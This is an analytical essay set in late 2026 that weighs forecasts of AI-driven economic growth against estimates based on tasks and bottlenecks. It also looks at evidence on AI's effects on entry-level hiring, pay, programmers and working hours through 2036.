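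If the share of work hours assisted by AI keeps rising by 1.5 percentage points a year, it will reach about 21 percent by mid-2036. An adoption curve through the same two figures gives 39 percent if AI can eventually help with half of all work hours, and 58 percent if it can help with all of them. We can't tell from two observations 18 months apart which path is right. Even if AI remains an assistant, all three would make the working day very different for many people, whether or not it got shorter.

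Workers now estimate that AI saves them about one minute for every three minutes of work it assists. If that ratio held, AI would save about 15, 27 and 40 minutes of work per person per day on the three paths. That time would move to other parts of the day only if workers got to keep it. In the Chamber of Commerce survey, 59 percent of AI users used the time they saved to do more or better work, while 28 percent used it to avoid overtime or extra hours.

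## Whether AI could transform the economy within ten years

If AI remains an assistant, it will save workers some minutes a day. Several researchers and heads of AI companies expect far more. They argue that AI will take over research, including research on AI itself, and then run robots that build more robots, making output grow many times faster than it does now. Most economists who have estimated AI's effect expect it to add no more than a few percent to output over a decade. These forecasts differ so much that it helps to start with what the growth rates mean.

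### What a growth rate does in ten years

An economy that grows at a yearly rate g is (1 + g)^10 times as large after ten years.

| Growth per year | Output after ten years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.28 times | 28 |
| 4% | 1.48 times | 18 |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 7 |
| 20% | 6.2 times | 4 |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 2.6 |
| 100% | 1,024 times | 1 |

The American economy has recently grown at around 2.5 percent a year. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects much higher forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of 30 percent "and beyond" in the coming decade. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which OODA Loop takes to mean 100 percent a year, although a doubling could take several years.

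In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy calculated that ten years of 20 percent annual economic growth would bring as much progress as about 90 years at the twentieth century's usual 2 percent, roughly the change from covered wagons to rockets.

### From AI research to robot factories

The case for such numbers begins with economic history. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but growth in world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. It accelerated because, for most of that time, more output meant more people. More food kept more children alive, and some of them grew up to invent better tools, which produced more food. In the late nineteenth century, families in richer countries began having fewer children. Machines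 and ideas kept multiplying, but the number of workers no longer rose with output, so growth stopped accelerating.

AI that could replace workers would restore the old loop, because a company can manufacture chips and robots. Suppose $100 worth of automated factories, including their robots, produces $50 worth of goods a year after covering repairs. If the owners spend half of that on more factories, the stock of factories grows by 25 percent a year, and they never run out of workers. If AI research also keeps improving the factories, the growth rate rises. Davidson calls growth "explosive" when world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, and asks only whether this could happen by 2100.

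Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the same threshold and the same condition, that AI can do nearly all the work people do. They review the main objections, such as regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should be very confident of it. In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

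The early dates come mostly from people who work at AI companies or used to. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described "powerful AI" as a country of geniuses in a data center, and thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. He expected 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in the five to ten years after it arrived. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeated an earlier suggestion that economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year "may be possible."

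In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that he expected AI systems to work out new insights in 2026, which they have, and that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* identifies robots helping to make more robots as the step that matters most for growth. People would have to build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, but those robots could then run the mines and factories that make the next ones. Altman's essay also imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025).

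The fastest scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading AI company in early 2027 and then speeds up research so much that by the end of the year it is far better than people at nearly everything. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented 2027 as a likely year, though their median estimate was somewhat later.

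*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a more careful version of the physical half of the argument. It assumes that AI can do any job a person can do remotely, and asks how fast an economy could then grow without any new science. It uses the 2017 American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. It calculates that if robots replace all the workers and the economy reinvests everything it makes, physical output doubles about once a year, or every 20 months if the economy reinvests only half.

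The robots themselves are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that replaces labor costing $30 an hour around the clock saves about $5,000 a week, so it pays for itself in six weeks.

Output in 2036 depends more on growth in the first few years after AI can do any remote job than on how fast the economy eventually grows. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools for making them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. If the whole economy followed that schedule, AI would have to be able to do any remote job by 2030 for output to quadruple by 2036, or by 2032 for it to double. If AI reached that level in 2035, output in 2036 would barely change. In August 2026, Binder judged that current systems were not close to that level and wrote that nobody knows whether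 AI will reach it in 2030 or 2050.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The early dates depend on AI improving itself, and the AI companies now publish figures on this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, since more code is not the same as more progress. In March 2026, it asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using the best model with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

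OpenAI's figure is similar. Its agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its people work, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Such a number depends heavily on what counts as a day of output. At Anthropic, some of the extra work is jobs that nobody would have done otherwise, like fixing old errors, and these are presumably worth less than the jobs people were already doing.

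Tests with a fixed goal show how uneven AI's abilities are. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster. In another project, the company had AI agents work on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing. But their method did not carry over well to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

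Choosing what to work on is the part of research that AI still does badly. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest the next step. Its best model made a better choice than the researcher 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the result doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than the staff.

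OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern," which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI reaches that stage in the summer of 2027, more than half a year before OpenAI's target. That gap doesn't affect a forecast for 2036, but whether the target is realistic does, and a fourfold gain in staff output makes it hard to dismiss.

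People may also choose to develop AI more slowly. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the same figures by calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory.

### Adding up the tasks

Economists usually start from the other end, with the tasks people do at work today. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a result called Hulten's theorem. It states that when some tasks get cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the share of the economy those tasks make up, multiplied by the average saving on them. For AI that mostly saves labor, the calculation is:

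gain = share of tasks affected × saving per task × labor's share of the cost

Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, first circulated the estimate in 2024. AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value. Using it would be profitable within ten years for only 23 percent of those. Early studies of call centers and writing tasks suggested an average labor saving of 27 percent, and labor made up 57 percent of the cost:

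0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

This comes to 0.7 percent over the decade, too small a gain for households to notice. The calculation is based on the AI of 2023, when a chatbot could draft a letter but could not complete a day's worth of programming.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, replaced the saving with newer evidence. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took 26 minutes on average. Some had no AI, and the others each had one of 13 models of different ages. With AI, they earned 81 percent more per minute at a fixed price per task, before bonuses for quality. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8 percent. Merali extended that trend to the middle of the coming decade:

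1.813 / 0.92^5 − 1 = 1.751

Each worker would then produce 175 percent more per hour than someone without AI. The estimate for the economy becomes:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

That is about 20 percent over ten years, or 28 times Acemoglu's figure. The 0.199 at the end matches the share of tasks by coincidence. The larger effect per task accounts for a factor of 6.5. The remaining factor of 4.3 comes from dropping the 23 percent, because Merali assumes that AI is now so cheap compared with professional wages that using it always pays. Last year's adoption figures don't support "always," and restoring the 23 percent would cut the estimate from 20 percent to under 5.

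The 175 percent also cannot go directly into the formula, because it measures extra output per hour and the formula uses the saving in cost, which cannot exceed 100 percent. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64 percent less time for each task. Putting 0.64 into the formula gives a gain of about 7 percent.

In the experiment, the strongest models working alone earned grades above 6 out of 7, but people using those models averaged about 4.35, no better than people using weaker ones. Their edits made the models' work worse, an effect that neither calculation includes. On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, AI brought little measurable gain, although the participants had only a simple chatbot, and agents have improved a lot since.

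Both estimates keep the share of tasks affected by AI at 19.9 percent, a 2023 figure that is probably now their most outdated input. If AI affected half of all tasks, a 64 percent saving would raise productivity by 18 percent. High and low forecasts disagree mainly about this share. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) observe in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that high forecasts assume AI can do almost any intellectual task, while low ones consider only what recent models could do.

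The low estimates also leave out research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that this is the most important channel, since AI that speeds up science would raise productivity growth every year instead of delivering a single gain. The criticism is fair, but a few extra percentage points of growth a year would still be far from explosive. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, simulated an economy in which AI fully replaces workers and compared it with one in which AI only assists them. Full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, and 2.6 in the median simulation. RAND presents this as an upper bound. Added to growth of 2.5 percent, those figures would multiply output over ten years by 1.8 and 1.6, which would make people much richer but fall far short of a factor of 13.8.

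### When one slow task holds up the rest

The main objection to explosive growth is that AI won't speed up everything. A bottleneck is a task that nobody can speed up and that therefore limits the output of everything depending on it. Its effect is easy to calculate. If tasks that make up a share s of all costs become k times cheaper, the same resources can produce

M = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as much as before. When AI makes those tasks free, s/k falls to zero and M is 1 / (1 − s). Take a firm that spends $50 of every $100 on tasks that AI can do. Once those are free, it can spend the whole $100 on the other half and make twice as much. If half of all costs lie in tasks that AI makes free and the rest can't be sped up, output at most doubles, however clever the AI is.

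| Share of costs that AI makes free | Most that output can grow | Same gain as yearly growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2.3% |
| 50% | 2 times | 7.2% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% |
| 95% | 20 times | 35% |

Growth of 30 percent a year for ten years would require AI to take over tasks that make up about 93 percent of all costs. Even the table's estimates are optimistic, because they assume displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, and a copywriter can't quickly become a surgeon. They also assume that each product still needs the same mix of tasks, which would put Merali's 20 percent gain out of reach. Labor in the affected tasks is 0.199 × 0.57, or 11 percent of all costs, so even if that labor were free, output would rise by no more than 13 percent. Reaching 20 percent would require AI to affect more tasks, or customers to switch to the products it makes cheaper.

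AI research has its own bottleneck, the computing power for experiments. If half of the time between an idea and a result is spent on staff work and half on waiting for computers, making the staff four times as fast makes research 1 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6, times as fast. The even split is only an example, but it shows how a company could report huge gains in output per employee and much smaller gains in how quickly its models improve.

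More computing power needs more electricity. Altman considers energy the binding constraint on building chips, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Even in Binder's scenario, where investors put large sums into the build-out, power generation takes four years to double.

Construction is slow for more ordinary reasons. AI can already help with drawings, cost estimates and permit applications. If these made up a fifth of the price of a house and became free, the house would be at most a fifth cheaper, because the buyer would still have to pay for the land, materials and people on site.

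In medicine, testing whether a treatment works in people is the slow part. If a new drug takes ten years and six of those are trials, making everything else instantaneous still leaves six years. Amodei, a former biologist, argues that trials take so long partly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and only a huge study can distinguish that from chance. A drug with twice the effect generally needs about a quarter as many patients. COVID-19 vaccines, which worked very well, received approval in nine months. AI could also develop hundreds of drugs at once, so a fixed delay for each would not limit how many become available together. Treatments for aging are harder to speed up because aging takes decades.

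Courts are a different kind of bottleneck, one that people created on purpose. A lawyer with an AI agent can draft a claim in minutes, but a judge has to hear it. If faster drafting doubled the number of claims and judges heard no more cases than before, people would wait longer for a verdict. Amodei would like AI to work alongside judges but does not propose replacing them.

Care may be the hardest part of the economy for AI to transform, since an hour of babysitting takes a babysitter an hour. When other industries become more productive, their wages rise, and nurseries have to raise pay to compete for staff. The price of care then goes up although the work has not changed, which economists call "cost disease".

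### Can AI widen the bottlenecks?

Supporters of explosive growth reasonably reply that bottlenecks can shrink. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining task. Robots could build power plants as well as cars. Amodei expects AI to find ways around obstacles over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals. On this view, care and law hardly affect the growth of physical output, because factories don't need services such as childcare to operate.

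Binder argues that if one state bans the robots, a neighbor that allows them will get rich, and that some government will eventually allow them.

The reply makes a convincing case that AI could eventually transform the economy, but a much weaker case that it could do so by 2036. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* accepts nearly all of the reply and still expects the change to take decades. It argues that regulation and other obstacles will slow AI down "for a while," and that AI will then get around them. Its example is a robot colony that starts on an asteroid in 2055 and doubles in size every year, with no permits to wait for and no jobs to protect.

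Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about when the necessary AI will arrive. That is true over a century, but in a forecast for 2036, a few years determine whether the economy has quadrupled or barely begun to change.

The argument that robots will go wherever governments allow them also works better for some goods and services than for others. A country that bans robot factories can import goods from a neighbor that allows them, but it can't import a house in Boston or a nurse's work on the night shift.

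### How growth would reach an ordinary day

US output grew by roughly a quarter between 2016 and 2025, but Americans shifted only about 32 minutes of their average day from one activity to another. If AI raised output by another 20 percent, people could afford better things and more services, but judging by that record, the increase would not by itself change how they divide their time. A larger effect would have to come through changes in working hours.

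Much faster growth would not necessarily reach households quickly either. An economy growing at Binder's maximum rate mostly makes machinery, materials, energy and factories. If robots build more robots and factories, output can double several times while nearby homes stay the same. Households without shares in the factories would depend on wages or the government for any part of the gains.

Even the leaders of the AI companies don't expect everything to change. Altman wrote that "in the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different," because people will still love their families. In the same essay, he wrote that in other important ways the decade was likely to be "wildly different from any time that has come before," a line that Second Thoughts quotes. Both could be true of the same year if AI changes laboratories and factories long before it changes family life. Something like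 this has already happened. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that when computers learned to hold a humanlike conversation, a goal of AI research for decades, many people at the company found it strange "how much daily life just kept going."

Services that reach people through a screen, such as advice, lessons, entertainment and paperwork, will probably change first, because a company can deliver them without building anything near the customer. Manufactured goods could follow once robots are plentiful.

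Housing will change more slowly, mainly because the old houses will still be there. The United States adds only about 1 percent to its stock of homes each year. If robots tripled that rate from 2031 on, about one in eight homes in 2036 would have been built in the previous five years, and nearly all the others would be homes that already exist today. Robots also can't create more land near city centers or remove neighbors' opposition to apartment blocks.

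A robot boom could make homes more expensive at first. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers in the early years, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. A family hoping to build a house in 2034, for example, might have to compete for workers with investors building robot factories.

Care work may change even later, partly because people may not want it to. Binder gives babysitting as an example of a job we might prefer to leave to humans even if a machine could do it. A parent who feels that way will gain little from cheap robots, and if wages elsewhere double, the price of a babysitter will too.

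## What automation does to jobs and working hours

The average American spent 199 minutes a day on paid work in 2025, and AI could change that work in three ways. Fewer people could have jobs, those with jobs could work shorter hours, or people could keep the same jobs and hours but do different tasks.

If everyone had Fridays off, a visitor from 2016 would notice the shorter hours almost at once. Lower employment would be harder to see, because people without work mostly spend the day at home, and the visitor would probably hear about it from relatives first. Changes in what people do at work would be obvious only inside an office.

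So far, the content of jobs has changed much more than working hours or the share of people employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the average private-sector workweek at 34.4 hours in November 2026, the same as in November 2016. The share of people aged 16 and over with a job was 59.3 percent, down from 59.7 percent in 2016. Time diaries show a larger fall in work, 17 minutes a day, partly because they include commuting. The diaries also leave out paid days off, which the payroll figures count as hours.

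### What happens when AI does 80 percent of a job

Automation reduces employment through displacement, when machines do tasks people used to do. It can also raise employment, because cheaper output attracts more customers and new technology creates new tasks, such as checking what an AI system has written.

Suppose a town has 100 translators, and AI takes over 80 percent of the work on each document. Twenty translators can now handle the old workload. All 100 keep their jobs only if customers order five times as many translations, which depends on how far the price falls and how strongly customers respond. Economists measure the response with the elasticity of demand, ε. An elasticity of 1 means that customers spend the same total amount whatever the price, so halving the price doubles the number of orders. The number of translators becomes

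L = 100 × 0.2 × (1/p)^ε

where p is the new price as a share of the old one. If wages were the only cost and AI is free, p is 0.2. If AI costs money, or the agency keeps some of the savings as profit, the price might only halve.

| Elasticity of demand | Translators if the price falls by 80% | Translators if the price falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 224 | 57 |
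| 2 | 500 | 80 |

If the price only halves, employment falls in every row, and keeping 100 people in work requires a demand elasticity of about 2.3. Arguments that cheaper output will protect jobs often assume that customers get the whole saving.

Automation has increased employment in some jobs and reduced it in others. The economist James Bessen found that power looms cut the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth by 98 percent during the nineteenth century, yet the number of American weavers rose, because most people owned few clothes and bought more as they got cheaper. Farm employment fell from about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 to fewer than 2 percent today, because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Weaving jobs also disappeared eventually, once people had enough cloth, so a job can grow for decades under automation and then shrink.

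Decades of better programming tools brought lower prices, many new products and more developers, according to TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University. Cloth followed a similar pattern in the early years of mechanization. Demand for tax returns has less room to grow, because a household needs only one a year.

### Fewer first jobs

The clearest sign of displacement so far is among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. The figure accounts for shocks that affected a whole firm, so company-wide cutbacks do not explain the decline.

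The gap has since grown to 19 percent, according to the same economists' August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. This figure leaves out the allowance for firms, so it compares with 15 percent a year earlier, not 13. About half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81, or 19 percent lower). Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

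Factors other than AI could explain the gap. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and technology firms had hired far too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they exclude technology firms and account for exposure to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before many people used generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

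Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which firms use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch. Two years after the launch, chatbots had changed pay and hours by no more than 2 percent on average, even among daily users.

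Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, which is hard to explain if firms were replacing junior workers with AI.

The Danish result has two weaknesses. The records stop in December 2024, before AI agents were in common use. A comparison between firms also misses the harm that one firm's use of AI does to another. If a company starts writing its own advertisements with a chatbot and drops its agency, the agency loses junior jobs whether or not it uses AI itself.

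Job advertisements suggest that AI has reduced demand for workers in some occupations. Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, compared occupations within the same industry in Texas, so a general slump in technology hiring cannot explain their result. Occupations whose share of automatable tasks was 10 percentage points higher had about 8 percent fewer postings by early 2025. They estimate that AI reduced total online postings in Texas by only 2.6 percent in 2025.

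AI probably explains part of the fall in entry-level hiring, but nobody has reliably measured how much. The long-term effect could matter more than the current fall. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job in 2026 will be 33 in 2036, when employers will want people with ten years' experience.

### Pay has held up

Davis, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, finds that pay is rising in the American industries most exposed to AI, when it should be falling if AI were simply replacing workers. Average weekly pay in the most exposed tenth of industries rose by 8.5 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. Employment in those industries has fallen by 1 percent since late 2022, while total employment grew by about 2.5 percent. In computer systems design, jobs fell by 5 percent and pay rose by 16.7 percent.

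Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, explains this by the difference between book knowledge and experience. AI can supply what textbooks teach, so it competes with new graduates who know little else. For senior colleagues, it takes over the dull work of looking things up and leaves more time for judgment.

To test this, Davis compared pay growth in 205 occupations, measuring the value of experience by the pay gap between experienced workers and beginners. In a typical occupation, exposure to AI made no clear difference to pay growth. A standard step up in exposure went with pay growth 0.28 percentage points lower in occupations where experience earns nothing extra, and about 0.2 points higher in those where it earns the most.

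An industry's average pay rises when firms stop hiring beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. If eight people earn $100,000 and two juniors earn $50,000, the average is $90,000. Without the juniors it is $100,000, or 11 percent higher. This could explain some of the jump in average pay in computer systems design.

Most workers are not gaining much. Hourly pay rose by 3 percent in the year to November 2026 while prices rose by 3.7 percent, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

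### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest estimates of lost work count jobs that employers never created. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research groups, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) add in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs.

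The number of missing jobs is the gap between actual employment and what it would have been if an earlier trend had continued, so it depends on the trend and on which industries are counted. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reached 2.3 million by extending the trend of 2010–2019, which began just after a deep recession. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, used a different group of office industries and got about 3 million. The fall of 700,000 is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on a projected trend. But high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also explain some of that fall, as the November report acknowledges.

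Even 1.5 million jobs is under 1 percent of American employment. If none of those 1.5 million people did any paid work, the average time worked per day would fall by less than two minutes.

Companies' own statements are a poor guide to how many jobs AI has replaced. Employers blamed AI for 121,401 job cuts announced from January to October 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?*. The monthly figure peaked at 38,579 in May and fell to 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace workers is unlikely to have dropped that sharply in five months. More likely, "AI" was a respectable reason to give investors in May and a less useful one by October. American employers also lay off or dismiss about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts blamed on AI come to less than 1 percent of the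 total over those ten months.

### Low unemployment, shrinking labor force

Unemployment in the United States fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, even though slightly fewer people had jobs. It fell because fewer people were looking for work. The labor force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, dropped from 62.5 to 61.8 percent. If it had stayed at 62.5 percent with the same number of people employed, unemployment would have been about 5.1 percent.

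AI could produce this pattern if discouraged graduates were giving up on finding work, but so could an aging population and lower immigration. Economists cited in International Business Times' *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* mention both retirements and tighter immigration. The number of people who want a job but aren't looking for one fell by 547,000 in November, which is evidence against the discouraged-graduate explanation, at least for that month. Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* reports close to 7.4 million job openings, most of them in white-collar fields.

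### Programmers, the furthest case

AI has radically changed what software engineers do. In October 2026, AI agents took part in one in three code changes proposed on GitHub, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier, according to Expansión's *Hay más empleos para programadores, pero la IA complica el camino* (2026). In a European survey described in Salivio's *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (2026), 94 percent of respondents said that people at their workplace used AI tools. A programmer from 2016 would be unfamiliar with how colleagues work, describing what they want in English, reading what the AI produces and asking for changes.

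Yet the United States had more software developers per head in 2025 than in 2021, and their average pay had risen slightly, to $148,000 (Lemire 2026, *The data does not show mass unemployment*). But *AI and Coder Employment*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve system, finds that coders' employment has grown much more slowly since ChatGPT than before, and that a slump in the industries that employ them does not account for the slowdown.

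The job site Indeed's index of software job postings fell from a peak of 233.8 in 2022 to 61.1 in May 2025, and had recovered only to 78.1 by October 2026. Most of the fall came before coding agents were any good, so AI can't have caused most of it. Experienced developers have benefited most from the recovery, while employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20 percent since 2024.

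The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects opposite trends for two jobs that most people would call the same thing. It expects the number of "computer programmers", who write code to someone else's specification, to fall by 7 percent between 2025 and 2035, partly because of AI. There were only 121,200 of them in 2024, so that would be a loss of perhaps 8,500 jobs. The bureau expects "software developers", who also design the systems, to gain about 174,700 jobs, according to UA.News' *US developer job openings rise nearly 15% despite AI*.

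Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide software engineering into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that works for the customer. AI has reduced the work of building, but they argue that better models alone won't eliminate the other two tasks. They add that if mass layoffs haven't come to software, where few regulations stand in the way, most other professions should be even safer.

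This is a good description of 2026. The "won't" in the title needs more support, because deciding and delivering are also tasks, and agents may be good at them by 2033. Demand for software may also be unusually high. If companies want far more software than they can afford, cheaper code creates work for developers, but the same saving in payroll processing may just mean fewer payroll clerks.

### Keynes and the 15-hour week

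If machines can do more, people could work less and still live better. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in the leading economies would be four to eight times as well off, and that a 15-hour week would satisfy their remaining urge to work.

Keynes was right about economic growth, as American output per person is now more than six times its 1930 level. But working hours remain far above his forecast. The average American worker works about 1,800 hours a year, or 35 a week. The average German worker, who has one of the shortest working years in the world, works about 1,340, or 26 a week.

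Timo Boppart and Per Krusell found that working hours in several rich countries fell by a little under half a percent a year over about 150 years. At half a percent a year, the American workweek would take about 170 more years to fall from 35 hours to 15. By 2036, the same rate would shorten the average workday by about 10 minutes.

Economists give several reasons why people didn't take more of their gains as free time. Higher pay lets people afford to work less, but it also means they give up more money for each hour off, and the two effects roughly cancel. Keynes thought most needs could be satisfied, except the desire to feel superior to others. That exception covers a lot, including competition for homes near good schools, where a family that cuts its hours loses out to families that don't. Claudia Goldin has shown that some careers, such as corporate law, pay far more per hour to people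 who are always available. American employers also pay for health insurance per employee, so two half-time employees cost more than one full-time employee.

People have gained some of the missing leisure outside the working week, by starting work later and spending many years in retirement. Men's working hours also fell, but women's entry into paid work offset much of that fall in the average. Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis found that these two changes left average working hours for Americans of prime working age about the same at the end of the twentieth century as at the start.

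So far AI is following this pattern. In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users put the time they saved into other work tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard report that far fewer took more leisure. New duties also use up some of the saved time. About 8 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, and about 17 percent had where the employer encouraged chatbot use. Teachers, for example, now check whether a pupil or a chatbot did the homework.

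### Trials of a four-day week

A four-day week would give workers their share of the savings as a day off. In the largest British trial, 61 companies with about 2,900 employees cut hours without cutting pay for six months in 2022. Revenue held steady, and 71 percent of employees reported less burnout at the end of the trial than at the start. Afterward, 56 of the companies kept the shorter hours, and at least 54 still had them a year later.

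Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues later combined four-day-week trials at 141 organizations in six countries, with 2,896 employees, in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2025). Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and health improved. Employees at 12 companies that kept their usual week did not see these improvements, but those companies are a weak control group because companies weren't randomly assigned. Firms that volunteer for a four-day week probably have slack to remove and managers who want it to succeed, and employees who want to keep the shorter week have a strong reason to report benefits.

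The four-day-week trials also cut hours by less than their name suggests. British participants went from about 38 hours a week to 34, not to the 32 of a four-day week. Policies that follow trials can cut hours by even less. Iceland's trials shortened the week from 40 hours to 35 or 36 for about 2,500 public employees. When unions then negotiated shorter hours for much of the country, some private-sector agreements took off only 35 minutes a week.

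If every American worker had their hours cut as much as the British participants did, average work time would fall by about 21 minutes a day. Adding the 32 minutes that had moved between activities by 2025 gives 53 minutes, a large change. Cutting hours that widely would take a law or a very tight labor market. The United States got its 40-hour week from a 1938 law that made employers pay extra for longer weeks, and it has passed no comparable law since.

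### What it would take for half of paid work to vanish

For half of paid work to disappear by 2036, total hours would have to fall by almost 7 percent a year for ten years, about fourteen times the historical rate. The effects of lost jobs and shorter weeks multiply, so hours would fall by about half if the share of people with jobs dropped from 59 to 42 percent and the average week from 34 hours to 24.

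Automating office work alone would leave most jobs in place. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37 percent of American jobs could be done entirely from home. If AI replaced all of them, 63 percent would remain, including most nursing, building, cooking and driving jobs. Automating a good part of those as well would require robots or driverless vehicles, which few firms own as of 2026.

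Employers would also have to adopt AI quickly. Workers now estimate that it saves 2.2 percent of their hours, and that share would have to reach 50 percent within ten years. Demand would have to stay low, with customers who pay less for legal advice neither buying more of it nor spending the money they save on restaurants and physiotherapy. Displaced workers would have to fail to find other work, and governments would have to let all this happen.

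*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a more conventional forecast of serious disruption from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation within a decade. It also projects that the economy will create more jobs than automation replaces. Even if all 16 million left work for good, that would be about one worker in ten, far short of half.

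Each of the conditions is possible, but they all have to hold by 2036, and several make others less likely. If AI could do most jobs, it would also make many things cheaper, which would raise demand and create new jobs. The main exception would be if AI could also do the new jobs as fast as they appeared.

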